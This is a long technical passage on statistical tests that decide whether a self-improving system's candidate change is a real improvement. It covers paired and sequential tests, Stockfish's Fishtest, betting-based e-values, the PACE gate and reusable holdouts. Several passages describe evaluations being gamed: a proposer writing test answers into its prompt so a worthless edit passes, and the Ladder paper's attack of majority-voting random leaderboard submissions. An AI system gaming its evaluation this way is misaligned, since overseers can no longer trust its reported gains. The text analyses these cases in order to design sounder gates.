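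Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid puzzle, a simulated car that must build up momentum to climb a hill, and advertising data from a large company. With 50 recorded episodes of the car task, the algorithm using the concentration inequality never changed the policy. It could certify improvements with 900 episodes, or with 400 if cross-validation kept the candidate close to the original policy. An incremental version using the bootstrap needed as few as 50. The permitted error rate was 5%, and the observed rate was zero on the grid and advertising tasks and below 0.6% on the car task.

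These rates support the method in practice more than they confirm its theorem, because the incremental runs reused test data between rounds, which strictly speaking voids the guarantee once the policy has changed. The guarantee also applied only to each round separately. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the original paper's bound on the chance of at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$.

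The baseline in these experiments was a fixed estimate of the initial policy's performance. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar rule to self-driving but uses the current incumbent's estimated performance as the baseline. A candidate replaces the incumbent if the lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds that baseline. This rule treats the incumbent's score as exact, although it is also an estimate. If the two estimates were independent and equally noisy, a nominal 5% rule of this type would accept an equally good candidate about 12% of the time. A bound on the paired difference avoids the problem because it accounts for the noise in both scores.

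### Better, or not much worse

The tests so far are superiority tests, since they ask for evidence that the candidate is better. A designer may settle for less if the candidate has some other advantage, such as a shorter prompt that costs less to run. A non-inferiority test asks only for evidence that any loss is smaller than a margin $\varepsilon$, so its null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ s(c')-s(c)\le-\varepsilon.$$

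The same data can pass one test and fail the other. For the prompt with 18 wins and 10 losses, an approximate 95% lower bound on the gain is −0.3 points, so the prompt fails the superiority test but passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point.

The weaker rule's drawback is that small losses add up when a system applies it repeatedly. Ten accepted edits that each lowered the agent's score by 0.8 points would all be within the 1-point margin, but together they would lower it by 8 points. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, require strict improvement for this reason. They credit Jean Feng and colleagues with a 2021 analysis of the same decline in medical prediction software, where it is called "bio-creep". One remedy is to compare each candidate with an older approved version as well as the latest, much as Thomas and colleagues kept their original baseline.

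### Certifying a model or a training procedure

A developer who trains a model at a lower learning rate and sees a better score could adopt the trained model itself, with its weights frozen, or the lower learning rate as a rule for all future training. Wu and colleagues point out that these need different evidence. For a frozen model, each observation is a new test example that both the old and new models attempt. For a training procedure, each observation is a new pair of training runs, because the result also depends on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

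Their main experiment certified a frozen model. They trained an image classifier for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then trained three copies for another 20 epochs at different learning rates. They chose the best copy on a separate development set and compared it with its parent on 25,000 images, drawn at random with replacement from a fixed pool. Only the copy was right on 3,941 images, and only the parent was right on 954, so the gate accepted the copy. On another 12,804 images that played no part in the decision, the parent's accuracy was 65.4% and the copy's was 77.4%.

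Three more copies were then made from the accepted model. The best one beat its parent by 0.43 points on the development set, so a greedy rule using those scores would have accepted it. On the 25,000 test images, however, it did better than its parent on 401 and worse on 405, and the gate rejected it. The rejection didn't prove the copy was worse, and on the final 12,804 images it was ahead by 0.04 points. Because the test images came from a fixed pool, the certificate for the accepted model covers accuracy on that pool, not on photographs in general.

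The test showed that one particular model was better, but not that training at the same learning rate would produce a better model next time. Showing that would require repeating the whole comparison with many seeds. Testing on 25,000 images took 31 seconds, but each extra 20-epoch training run took about 23 minutes, so each repeat would take more than 40 minutes.

With so few observations, the general-purpose bounds are almost useless. In an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Wu and colleagues recorded an average gain of 2.35 points over 25 pairs of training runs, but the reported empirical Bernstein lower bound was −79.66 points. At the 5% level with $n = 25$, the bound's last term, which reflects the full range of possible scores, subtracts 72 points by itself. With five more pairs, the bound was −66.12. A t-test would give a far narrower range, but it assumes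 that gains across seeds are roughly normal.

A certificate for a procedure concerns the average over seeds, so it doesn't cover each model the procedure produces. A system that adopts a certified training rule can still get a bad model from an unlucky seed, so it needs to test each model separately before installing it.

### How many accepted changes are false

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that is no better. The share of accepted changes that are false can differ from 5%, because it also depends on how many proposals are real improvements.

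Suppose 50 of every 1,000 proposals are real improvements and the test has 60% power, so it accepts 30 of them. If the other 950 make no difference, the test accepts 5% of those, or about 47.5. Roughly 61% of the accepted changes are therefore false acceptances. In general, if a share $\pi$ of proposals are real improvements, the false share is

$$\Pr(\text{false}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi)+\text{power}\times\pi}.$$

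| Proposals that are real improvements | Accepted changes that are false |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 1% | 89% |

These figures assume 60% power, a 5% significance level and useless proposals that have exactly zero effect. If some of those proposals were harmful, the false share would be lower, because harmful proposals pass less often. Cutting the false share from 61% to 10% would require a significance level of about 0.35% and enough extra tasks to keep power at 60%.

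ZayxShawn's experiments show both ends of this table. In one set of runs, one edit brought a large real gain. A fixed-size paired test accepted only that edit, while 30–42% of the greedy rule's acceptances were false according to a separate check on 120 fresh problems. In another set, no large gain was available and the agent's answers varied at random. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the greedy rule accepted about 15 changes per run, 72% of them false. The paired test accepted only 0.7 per run, but 67% of those were false too. The 67% figure is very uncertain because it comes from about two acceptances over three runs, but it is consistent with the arithmetic, since a test can't select good changes when almost none are proposed.

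A Bayesian rule includes the share of good proposals in the decision. It starts with a prior probability that a candidate is a real improvement and updates it with the test result:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{real}\mid\text{data})}{\Pr(\text{not real}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{real})}{\Pr(\text{not real})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{data}\mid\text{real})}{\Pr(\text{data}\mid\text{not real})}.$$

The prompt with 18 wins and 10 losses has a p-value of 0.092 regardless of how many proposals are real improvements, but the probability that this one is real depends on that share. Its result is at most 3.2 times as likely under a real improvement as under a neutral edit, and the ratio is that high only for an improvement that would win 18 of every 28 disagreements on average. The probability that this one is real therefore rises to at most 14% if 5% of proposals are real improvements, and to at most 76%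 if half are.

The designer can then weigh the probability against the harm each error would do. A 76% chance of a real gain may be enough to accept a prompt edit that is easy to undo, even if the result fails a test at the 5% level. But a Bayesian rule doesn't guarantee a limit on the false-acceptance rate for every useless candidate, and a poor prior makes its probabilities unreliable. The Bayesian rules in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* use the record of earlier candidates. That record can become misleading as the agent improves, because the easy gains run out and a smaller share of new proposals are real improvements.

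## Testing while the evidence comes in

An evaluator that fixes the number of tasks in advance often runs more than it needs to reach a decision. If an edited prompt wins the first 15 tasks on which the two versions differ, another hundred tasks are very unlikely to change the decision. But checking the p-value after every task and accepting the candidate once it drops to 5% makes the test unreliable, because each check gives a worthless candidate another chance to pass by luck.

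Repeated testing makes the evaluator more likely to accept a worthless edit to the mathematics agent. Suppose such an edit wins or loses each disagreement by a coin toss, and the evaluator applies the exact test after each one. Its chance of having passed at least once is 5% after 8 disagreements, 10% after 18 and 12% after 28, compared with 4.4% for a single test after 28. With an unlimited supply of problems, the edit would almost certainly pass eventually. Sequential tests also allow checking after every disagreement, but they require stronger evidence before stopping.

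### Wald's two limits

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War, for quality control in factories. It needs two exact hypotheses. For the mathematics agent, $H_0$ could be that the candidate wins half of the disagreements, and $H_1$ that it wins three quarters. After each disagreement $x_i$, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better $H_1$ explains the results so far:

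$$\Lambda_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Pr(x_i\mid H_1)}{\Pr(x_i\mid H_0)}.$$

A win multiplies the ratio by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. The evaluator accepts the candidate when the ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, rejects it when the ratio falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise runs another problem. $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of accepting under $H_0$, and $\beta$ is the permitted chance of rejecting under $H_1$. With both at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19, so the evaluator accepts a candidate that wins its first eight problems and rejects one that loses its first five.

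Constant checking does no harm here because every sequence of results that ends in acceptance is at least 19 times as likely under $H_1$ as under $H_0$. These sequences have a total probability of about 95% under $H_1$, so their total probability under $H_0$ is at most about 95%/19, or 5%.

If either hypothesis is exactly true, this test needs about 20 disagreements on average, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 40. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer disagreements on average under either hypothesis. The advantage shrinks if the truth lies between the two, because the ratio then drifts slowly and can take a long time to reach a limit.

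### Stockfish and its testing system

Stockfish, a free chess program stronger than any human player, has used this kind of test for years. When a contributor proposes a patch, volunteers' computers play the patched version (the candidate) against the current one (the incumbent) on a public system called Fishtest. People, rather than the program itself, write the patches, and maintainers make the final decision on merging them.

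According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a normal patch has to pass two tests in a row. Each side has 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move in the first test, and six times as long in the second. The system plays games in pairs and scores each pair as a unit, with five possible results from two losses to two wins. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that this takes far fewer games than scoring each game separately. The test is a generalised version of Wald's test that estimates unknown quantities, such as how often games are drawn, from the results.

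Each of the two hypotheses specifies a size of improvement. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists them as 0 and 2 points of normalised Elo for the short games and 0.5 and 2.5 for the long ones. Normalised Elo measures a difference in playing strength relative to the noise in a game, and two points are about 0.6% of the standard deviation of one game's result. The limits on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio are ±2.94, the logarithm of 19, which gives an error rate of 5% on each side.

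The share of patches that pass depends on what contributors submit, and Stockfish's guide gives no figure for it. The bounds do determine the chance for a patch of a given size. By Wald's approximations, and assuming that the patch helps equally at both speeds, the chances are:

| True gain (normalised Elo) | Passes short test | Passes long test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
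| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 99% | 99% |

Useless patches almost never pass, but most patches worth a single point fail too. The guide allows contributors to bundle patches that narrowly failed and test them together. It limits a bundle to two trivial patches, which makes it harder to keep resubmitting failures until one passes by chance.

Testing for improvements this small takes many games. A patch at either bound takes about 160,000 games per test on average, and one halfway between them takes about 260,000. A patch that makes the program 2 points weaker fails after about 60,000. The number of games is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the bounds, so a test of 0 against 10 points, which the Chessprogramming Wiki suggests for most weaker programs, would need roughly 6,000.

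The number of games a test takes varies widely. One patch, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1359* (2025), passed a short test after 14,992 games. Another, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026), passed its two tests after 78,172 and 44,360 games. Patches that pass, as both of these did, tend to be the larger improvements or the luckier ones.

Patches that simplify the code only have to be shown to do little damage. They are tested with bounds of −1.75 and 0.25 points, which makes the test a sequential non-inferiority test. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1810* (2025) records one such patch that passed after 236,896 games with exactly 61,683 wins and 61,683 losses. An even score is closer to a gain of 0.25 than to a loss of 1.75, and over that many games the difference was enough for the patch to pass. Half the time, the same rule would pass a patch that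 actually weakened play by 0.75 points.

The accepted changes have made each recent major version of Stockfish stronger than the last. In the project's own matches against the previous major version, Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 ordinary Elo points, Stockfish 17 up to 46, Stockfish 18 up to 46, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, up to 44. A 44-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 56%. Much of the gain may come from new neural networks, though these go through the same tests. Nobody has run a parallel Stockfish under a greedy rule, so we can't tell from the releases how much the strict tests contributed.

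### Evidence as winnings

Another way to build a sequential test is to treat it as a bet against the hypothesis that the candidate is no better. A gambler starts with wealth $E_0=1$ and, before each disagreement, stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the candidate. The wealth is multiplied by $1+\lambda$ if the candidate wins and by $1-\lambda$ if it loses:

$$E_n=(1+\lambda)^{W}(1-\lambda)^{L},\qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

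where $W$ and $L$ count the wins and losses so far. If the candidate is worthless, a win and a loss are equally likely and the expected multiplier is $\tfrac12(1+\lambda)+\tfrac12(1-\lambda)=1$. If it is harmful, losses are more likely and the expected multiplier is below 1. In neither case can the gambler expect to make money. The gate accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, or 20 at the 5% level.

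Ville's inequality limits how often this happens by luck. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. If that happens with probability $q$, the expected final wealth is at least $q/\alpha$. No rule for when to stop can make a fair or unfavourable game profitable, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. Therefore

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_n E_n\ge \frac1\alpha\Big)\le\alpha .$$

The bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the evaluator can check the evidence after each problem and stop for any reason, including a tight budget. *Betting on Bets* (2026) defines an e-process as a nonnegative running quantity whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at any stopping time.

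With $\lambda=0.5$ the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.5, as in the Wald example. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) explains this connection between a likelihood ratio and a bettor's wealth. Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 25.6, which is past the threshold of 20. The main difference from Wald's test is that the bet has no lower limit, so testing a weak candidate continues until the problems run out without the wealth reaching 20.

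The freedom to stop at any time has a price, which shows in the number of wins each test requires at the 5% level:

| Losses | Wins needed, exact test at a fixed size | Wins needed, bet with $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 25 |

On small test sets the bet is much stricter than its nominal level, because there are seldom enough disagreements to reach the threshold of 20. If the two prompts differ on a fifth of problems and the evaluator has 40, a worthless edit passes about 0.3% of the time, far below the permitted 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes how a designer who commits to a maximum number of observations can use a lower threshold at the same error level. The evaluator may still stop early, but continuing past the maximum could break the guarantee.

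The size of the stake matters too. With $\lambda=0.5$, the wealth shrinks in the long run unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but it has at most a 49% chance of being accepted, even with unlimited problems. The edit worth 5 points in the first example wins 62.5% and has about a 2% chance of being accepted with 40 problems. A stake of 0.25 suits this edit better, but accepting it would still take about 95 disagreements, or 475 problems, on average.

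### PACE

In June 2026 ZayxShawn applied this bet to self-improving agents. The gate, Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation (PACE), applies the bet to the problems where the incumbent and the candidate disagree, with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.05$. The experiments compared PACE with the greedy rule in the same two settings used for the fixed-size paired test.

In the setting with one large gain, the gain came from removing a harmful instruction that ZayxShawn had planted in the starting prompt. Over five runs at each size, the results on 120 fresh problems were:

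| Model | Rule | Changes per run | False | Gain in accuracy (points, ± SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 ± 3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 ± 4 |
| 3 billion parameters | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 ± 30 |
| 3 billion parameters | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 ± 4 |

In every run, PACE made only the one useful change. With the larger model, the greedy rule sometimes accepted an edit that did serious damage, which explains the wide spread in its results. ZayxShawn treats the 20-point difference in average gain as within the noise of five runs. At 1.5 billion parameters, PACE also used 18% fewer problem evaluations than the greedy rule (1,712 against 2,080) because it stopped early on clear cases.

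A 57-point gain is easy to detect because it means about 23 more wins than losses on 40 problems. When the planted instruction was milder, removing it added about 18 points. In that test, PACE gained 14 points with no false acceptances. The greedy rule gained the full 18, but 17% of its changes were harmful.

In the setting without a large gain, ZayxShawn sampled the agent's answers at a temperature of 0.7. The averages over three runs were:

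| Model | Greedy: changes per run | False | Greedy: change in accuracy | PACE: changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The greedy rule kept rewriting the prompt in response to noise. This mostly hurt the smaller models, and even there the harm is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 7 points at 1.5 billion parameters. With the largest model, the rule accepted 13 changes per run, all labelled false, but performance ended up no worse, so false acceptances can be useless without being harmful.

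PACE's 0.3 changes per run amounts to one change over three runs. ZayxShawn reports a false share of 33%, which a single change can produce only if the share is averaged across runs, with runs that had no changes counted as zero. If so, the one change accepted at each of the two smaller sizes was false. Two false acceptances in nine runs is still very few compared with the greedy rule's total of nearly 150 changes.

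The labels are estimates. An edit worth 1 or 2 points can easily show no gain on 120 problems and count as false. The check also used a temperature of zero, so an edit that helped only when answers were sampled would have counted as false too. Such errors could shift the greedy rule's 72% somewhat, but they can't explain why it made so many more changes.

The pattern held on SVAMP, a second arithmetic benchmark, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. In the no-gain setting, the greedy rule made 12 to 16 changes per run, 67–93% of them false, while PACE made none. PACE also found the planted improvement at every setting ZayxShawn tried, with $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.10 and between 20 and 80 problems.

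These results make a good case for using some test, but a weaker case for making it sequential, because the fixed-size paired test did about as well in both settings. ZayxShawn writes that the fixed-size test gets worse at other settings, but the sensitivity results give figures only for PACE, the greedy rule and a third method. The evidence also comes from one author, one family of small models and three to five runs per setting. The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a hundred worthless candidates could produce up to five false acceptances on average.

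### When the test problems have shaped the candidate

The inequality behind PACE assumes that a worthless candidate wins each disagreement with probability at most one half, given the earlier results. This is true if the problems are fresh draws that played no part in creating the candidate. ZayxShawn's loop reuses the same 40 problems in every round, and their results determine which prompt the next edit starts from.

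The assumption fails in the extreme case where the proposer sees ten problems the incumbent got wrong and writes their answers into the prompt. The edit wins all ten disagreements, the wealth passes 20 at the eighth, and the gate accepts the edit even though it doesn't help on new problems. The probability of a false acceptance was close to 100% because the bet's premise was false, although the betting was otherwise done correctly.

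ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem treats each candidate as fixed and leaves the effect of reusing data as an empirical question. The preprint nevertheless presents an anytime-valid test as the answer to an unlimited number of adaptively chosen looks at the same data. Ville's inequality allows unlimited looks at the results for one candidate, but it provides no protection when earlier looks at the same problems have influenced the next candidate.

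The experiments don't show how much this matters, because the gate is so strict on 40 problems that a moderate bias would go unnoticed. If the two prompts got different results on a fifth of the problems, and fitting to the test problems let a worthless edit win 60% of those instead of half, the edit would pass about 1.4% of the time, still within the limit. If it won 75% of them, it would pass about 8% of the time. A proposer that studied its failures more closely than ZayxShawn's could plausibly reach that level. Reuse can also hurt good candidates, because an incumbent that was accepted partly through luck on these 40 problems is hard to beat on them.

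Random variation in the answers causes a related problem. *PRECEPT* (2026), which describes a coding agent that improves its own security principles, notes that the failures used to choose revisions are partly due to chance. If an agent has a 60% chance of solving each problem and fails 16 of 40, running it again on those 16 will solve about ten. A gate that compared the candidate's new answers with the incumbent's old failures would therefore credit the candidate with about ten wins even if it were no better. To avoid this, *PRECEPT* runs both versions again on each task. PACE's algorithm also evaluates both, which avoids the problem as long as the incumbent's answers are new.

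If the candidate has learned the particular problems it is tested on, a bet on its new answers to them can only show that it is better on those 40 problems. Fishtest's evidence is stronger because each patch plays new games that had no influence on how its author wrote it. An agent's evaluator could do the same by drawing new problems for each candidate, but ZayxShawn points out that such agents rarely have a steady supply of new problems with known answers.

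## Using the same test set again and again

When an agent tests every candidate on the same held-out problems, those problems are no longer independent of the candidates after the first round, and a sequential test doesn't fix this. Statisticians call it adaptive data analysis when the choice of what to test depends on earlier results from the same data.

### The luckiest of many candidates

Reuse causes a milder problem even if the evaluator lists all the candidates before testing any of them. Suppose every edit is worthless, winning on a tenth of problems, losing on another tenth and making no difference on the rest. On 200 problems, the measured lead of one such edit averages zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points. If the edits' results are independent, the best of 10 will lead by about 5 points on average, the best of 100 by 8 and the best of 1,000 by 10. This selection bias is of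 order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ for $k$ candidates and $n$ problems.

The evaluator can allow for it. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all $k$ candidates at once, gives

$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than }\varepsilon)\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

At the 5% level, scoring 1,000 candidates to a given accuracy takes less than three times as many problems as scoring one. The evaluator could also retest the top-scoring candidate on new problems. But the inequality requires that the list of candidates not depend on the scores. If it does, the error can be far larger.

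### A high score from random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied machine-learning competitions on sites such as Kaggle, where entrants upload predicted labels and a public leaderboard scores them against hidden ones. They described an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. With yes-or-no labels, the entrant does the following:

1. Upload $k$ lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
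3. For each label, submit the majority answer among the lists kept.

With 4,000 hidden labels, the lists that survive step 2 are right about 50.6% of the time on average. One such list is almost useless, but a majority vote among hundreds adds up their small advantages. The false gain is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows much faster than the bias from picking the single best list. A normal approximation gives these scores:

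| Lists uploaded | Best single list | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.8% | 71% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attacker saw the scores but none of the labels. The leaderboard showed a large gain, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

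An agent could do much the same without intending to cheat. If its proposer merges fifty edits that each scored slightly above the incumbent, it is combining lucky guesses as in step 3. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who followed a similar and quite ordinary procedure. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 attributes of pure noise, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then built a classifier in which the 500 most strongly correlated attributes voted on the label. It scored over 63% on the holdout set.

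### New problems for every candidate

The evaluator can avoid this difficulty by drawing new problems for each candidate, as Fishtest does with new games. The number of problems needed then grows in proportion to the number of candidates. An evaluator who divides 2,000 problems among 100 candidates has only 20 for each, and the standard error of the measured lead rises from 1 point to 10. The evaluator can afterwards give the used problems to the proposer as examples to learn from.

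### Telling the proposer less

A candidate can depend on the test set only through what the proposer has learned about it. If the proposer could have received $N$ different sequences of answers so far, it could submit at most $N$ different candidates to the next test, ignoring random choices unrelated to the test set. Each of those candidates was fixed before the evaluator drew the test problems. A test at level $\alpha/N$ therefore keeps the chance of a false acceptance at or below $\alpha$, whichever sequence occurred.

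Suppose the evaluator reveals only whether each candidate passed. By the hundredth candidate there are $2^{99}$ possible histories, and at the 5% level the exact test would require 104 straight wins instead of the usual 5. But if the evaluator allows at most four acceptances, no more than three of the first 99 candidates can have passed. That leaves 161,800 histories, and 22 straight wins are enough. Dwork and colleagues use this counting argument in an algorithm called SparseValidate. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies it to self-improving agents through a gate called REUSE, which releases only its decisions and divides an error budget among all possible decision histories.

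Thresholdout, the reusable holdout algorithm of Dwork and colleagues, can also return scores. It is meant for an analyst who works freely on a training set and checks the results on a holdout set. For each query, the algorithm compares the average score on the two sets. If the gap is below a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from an overfitting budget $B$. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

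The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single example can affect the output. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer to $m$ queries is within $\tau$ of the true value for as long as the budget lasts, provided that the holdout set has at least

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)\cdot\min\!\Big\{B,\sqrt{B\ln(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau)}\Big\}$$

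examples. The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with $n$, and the number that overfit can grow almost as fast as $n^2$. The formula hides very large constants. For 1,000 queries, a budget of 10 and answers within 5 points with 95% confidence, the theorem's conditions require about 70 million holdout examples. In the noise experiment, Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than the proof allows. With 10,000 holdout examples, Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting, and its estimates were off by no more than about 4 points.

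Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, which only need an accurate score for the best entry so far. If a new entry beats the previous best by more than a step $\eta$, the Ladder publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. Only about $1/\eta$ such improvements can occur, so there are relatively few possible sequences of published scores. After $k$ entries, the error in the best score is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, however the entrant chooses them. No method can guarantee an error below order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even for a list of entries fixed in advance.

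The Ladder sets no limit on the number of entries, but its guarantee also requires a large test set. To keep the best score within 10 points of the truth over 1,000 adaptive entries with 95% confidence, the theorem requires more than 40,000 test examples, even with the best choice of $\eta$. A fixed list of 1,000 entries would need about 530. The entrant also doesn't learn how close a failed entry came, so a self-improving agent would need separate problems for studying its near misses. The test set must be larger still if one entrant controls several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $M/\epsilon^3$ for $M$ accounts. Ten agents that share their findings but have separate Ladders on one test set would count as ten accounts.

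### Limiting what the system may become

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, restrict the candidates instead of the feedback. The designer chooses a family of predictors $\mathcal{G}_K$ before seeing the validation set. Its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way, must be at most $K$. A family with a high VC dimension can fit almost anything, including noise. The rule accepts a candidate only if it meets two conditions:

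$$\hat R_V(h_{new})\le\hat R_V(h_{old})-(2\varepsilon_V+\tau)\qquad\text{and}\qquad h_{new}\in\mathcal{G}_K.$$

Here $\hat R_V$ is the average loss on the validation set, and lower is better. With probability at least $1-\delta_V$, the quantity $\varepsilon_V$, of order $\sqrt{(K+\log(1/\delta_V))/n_V}$, bounds the gap between validation loss and true loss for every member of the family simultaneously. When the bound holds, errors in the two scores can account for at most $2\varepsilon_V$ of the measured gain, so the true loss must have fallen by at least $\tau$. The system can reuse the validation set any number of times because the bound already covers every predictor it could propose. Under the theorem, the final predictor's loss is also within a term of order $\sqrt{(K+\log(1/\delta))/m}$ of the lowest in the family, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $m$ is the number of training examples.

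The theorem assumes that all examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that the training and validation sets are independent, and that losses lie between 0 and 1. The result about the final predictor also requires the learner to choose the predictor with the lowest training loss. The guarantee holds only if nobody uses the validation set to choose the family, the cap $K$ or the thresholds. A designer who raises the cap after disappointing validation results loses the guarantee and needs a new validation set or a reusable holdout.

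Even if the unspecified constant in $\varepsilon_V$ is only 1, a family with $K=100$ needs about 165,000 validation examples to bring $2\varepsilon_V$ down to 5 points. For common neural networks, Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest a cap based on $W\log W$, where $W$ is the number of weights. By the same calculation, a network with a million weights would need more than 20 billion examples.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin also prove that if the family the system can reach has no upper limit on its VC dimension, no learning guarantee can hold for every data distribution. This is a worst-case result, and large networks often do well on new data despite enormous VC dimensions. They reply that the risk builds up over hundreds of edits. In their simulation, an agent that kept expanding its capacity finished with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 under the two-part rule. That rule includes a validation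 test as well as a cap, so the comparison doesn't show how much the cap contributed.

### Fresh draws from a fixed pool

In Wu and colleagues' image-classifier experiment, both tests drew from the same pool of 49,968 images. Each test used about 19,600 distinct images, so the two must have shared thousands. An appendix to the paper proves that this reuse doesn't invalidate the test for accuracy on the pool.

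Once the evaluator has frozen both versions, their score difference on each of the $m$ images in the pool is a fixed number $d_j$, whether or not anyone has computed it. A new random draw picks each image with probability $1/m$, so the expected difference is

$$\mu_D=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}d_j,$$

regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. The test therefore remains valid even if the proposer has studied every image. The draws must be new, however. If the evaluator recounts an old sample, or the proposer sees the current draws before choosing the candidate, the argument fails.

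The result applies only to the pool. A candidate that has memorised the label of every image in the pool has a higher $\mu_D$ and should pass, even if it is no better on other photographs. An evaluator could compute $\mu_D$ exactly by running both versions on the whole pool. At the speed of the original tests, this would take about a minute and leave no sampling error to test for. The more important uncertainty is how well the pool represents other images, and new draws from the pool can't reduce it. In this short run, the accepted gain did carry over almost exactly to the images set aside for the final check.

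### Years of reuse on ImageNet and Kaggle

Image-recognition researchers tested their classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for years, and had good theoretical reason to expect serious overfitting. In 2019 Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs following the original procedure. Accuracy was lower on the new photographs, but classifiers that did better on the old set generally did better on the new one. Roelofs and colleagues then compared public and final scores across many Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting in most of them. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) summarises this research as showing that gains on old benchmarks largely carry over to new data.

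Blum and Hardt had seen the same in a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. Some 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, scored publicly on 3,600 examples and privately on another 8,400. The leading entries did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones, a difference within normal random variation.

They suggest that people may be applying the Ladder without knowing it. A researcher who looks at the test score only to see whether a new model clearly beats the old one learns very little about the test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* offers a related explanation based on compression. Even after a long search, a short recipe may be enough to reproduce the final model from the training data, and a short recipe can't contain much information about the test set. If the recipe is 20 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000, the counting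 argument limits the error in the score to about 10 points, with 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence. Covering every sequence of 1,000 scores reported to four digits would raise the limit to 68 points, which is useless.

### Whether automated loops are different

Kaggle hid the test labels from entrants and limited how often they could resubmit. Entrants also knew that a private test set would decide the final ranking. A self-improving agent may have none of these restrictions, and published self-improvement loops often use far fewer test problems.

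In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) found that an average of 45.59% of the updates a greedy gate accepted in such loops were inferior, across three benchmarks and two language models. They name two causes of such errors, noise in small samples and overfitting from reused validation data, but the figure doesn't separate them. On 20 problems, noise alone would give the best of 50 worthless edits like those described earlier a lead of about 22 points. Their own gate requires more evidence from tasks it has used before, and the designer has to choose how much more.

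*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tests research agents more directly. One agent searches for a good model using validation scores. A second agent then tries to reproduce the result from only a short prompt and the training data. If the gain came from peculiarities of the validation set, the second agent should fail. The paper also finds that the same agents can overfit when they have access to the validation data itself. Access is therefore a better guide to the risk than the number of rounds. A proposer that sees only accept or reject on thousands of hidden problems is in much the same position as a Kaggle entrant, while one that reads its failures on 40 problems can write the answers into its next edit.

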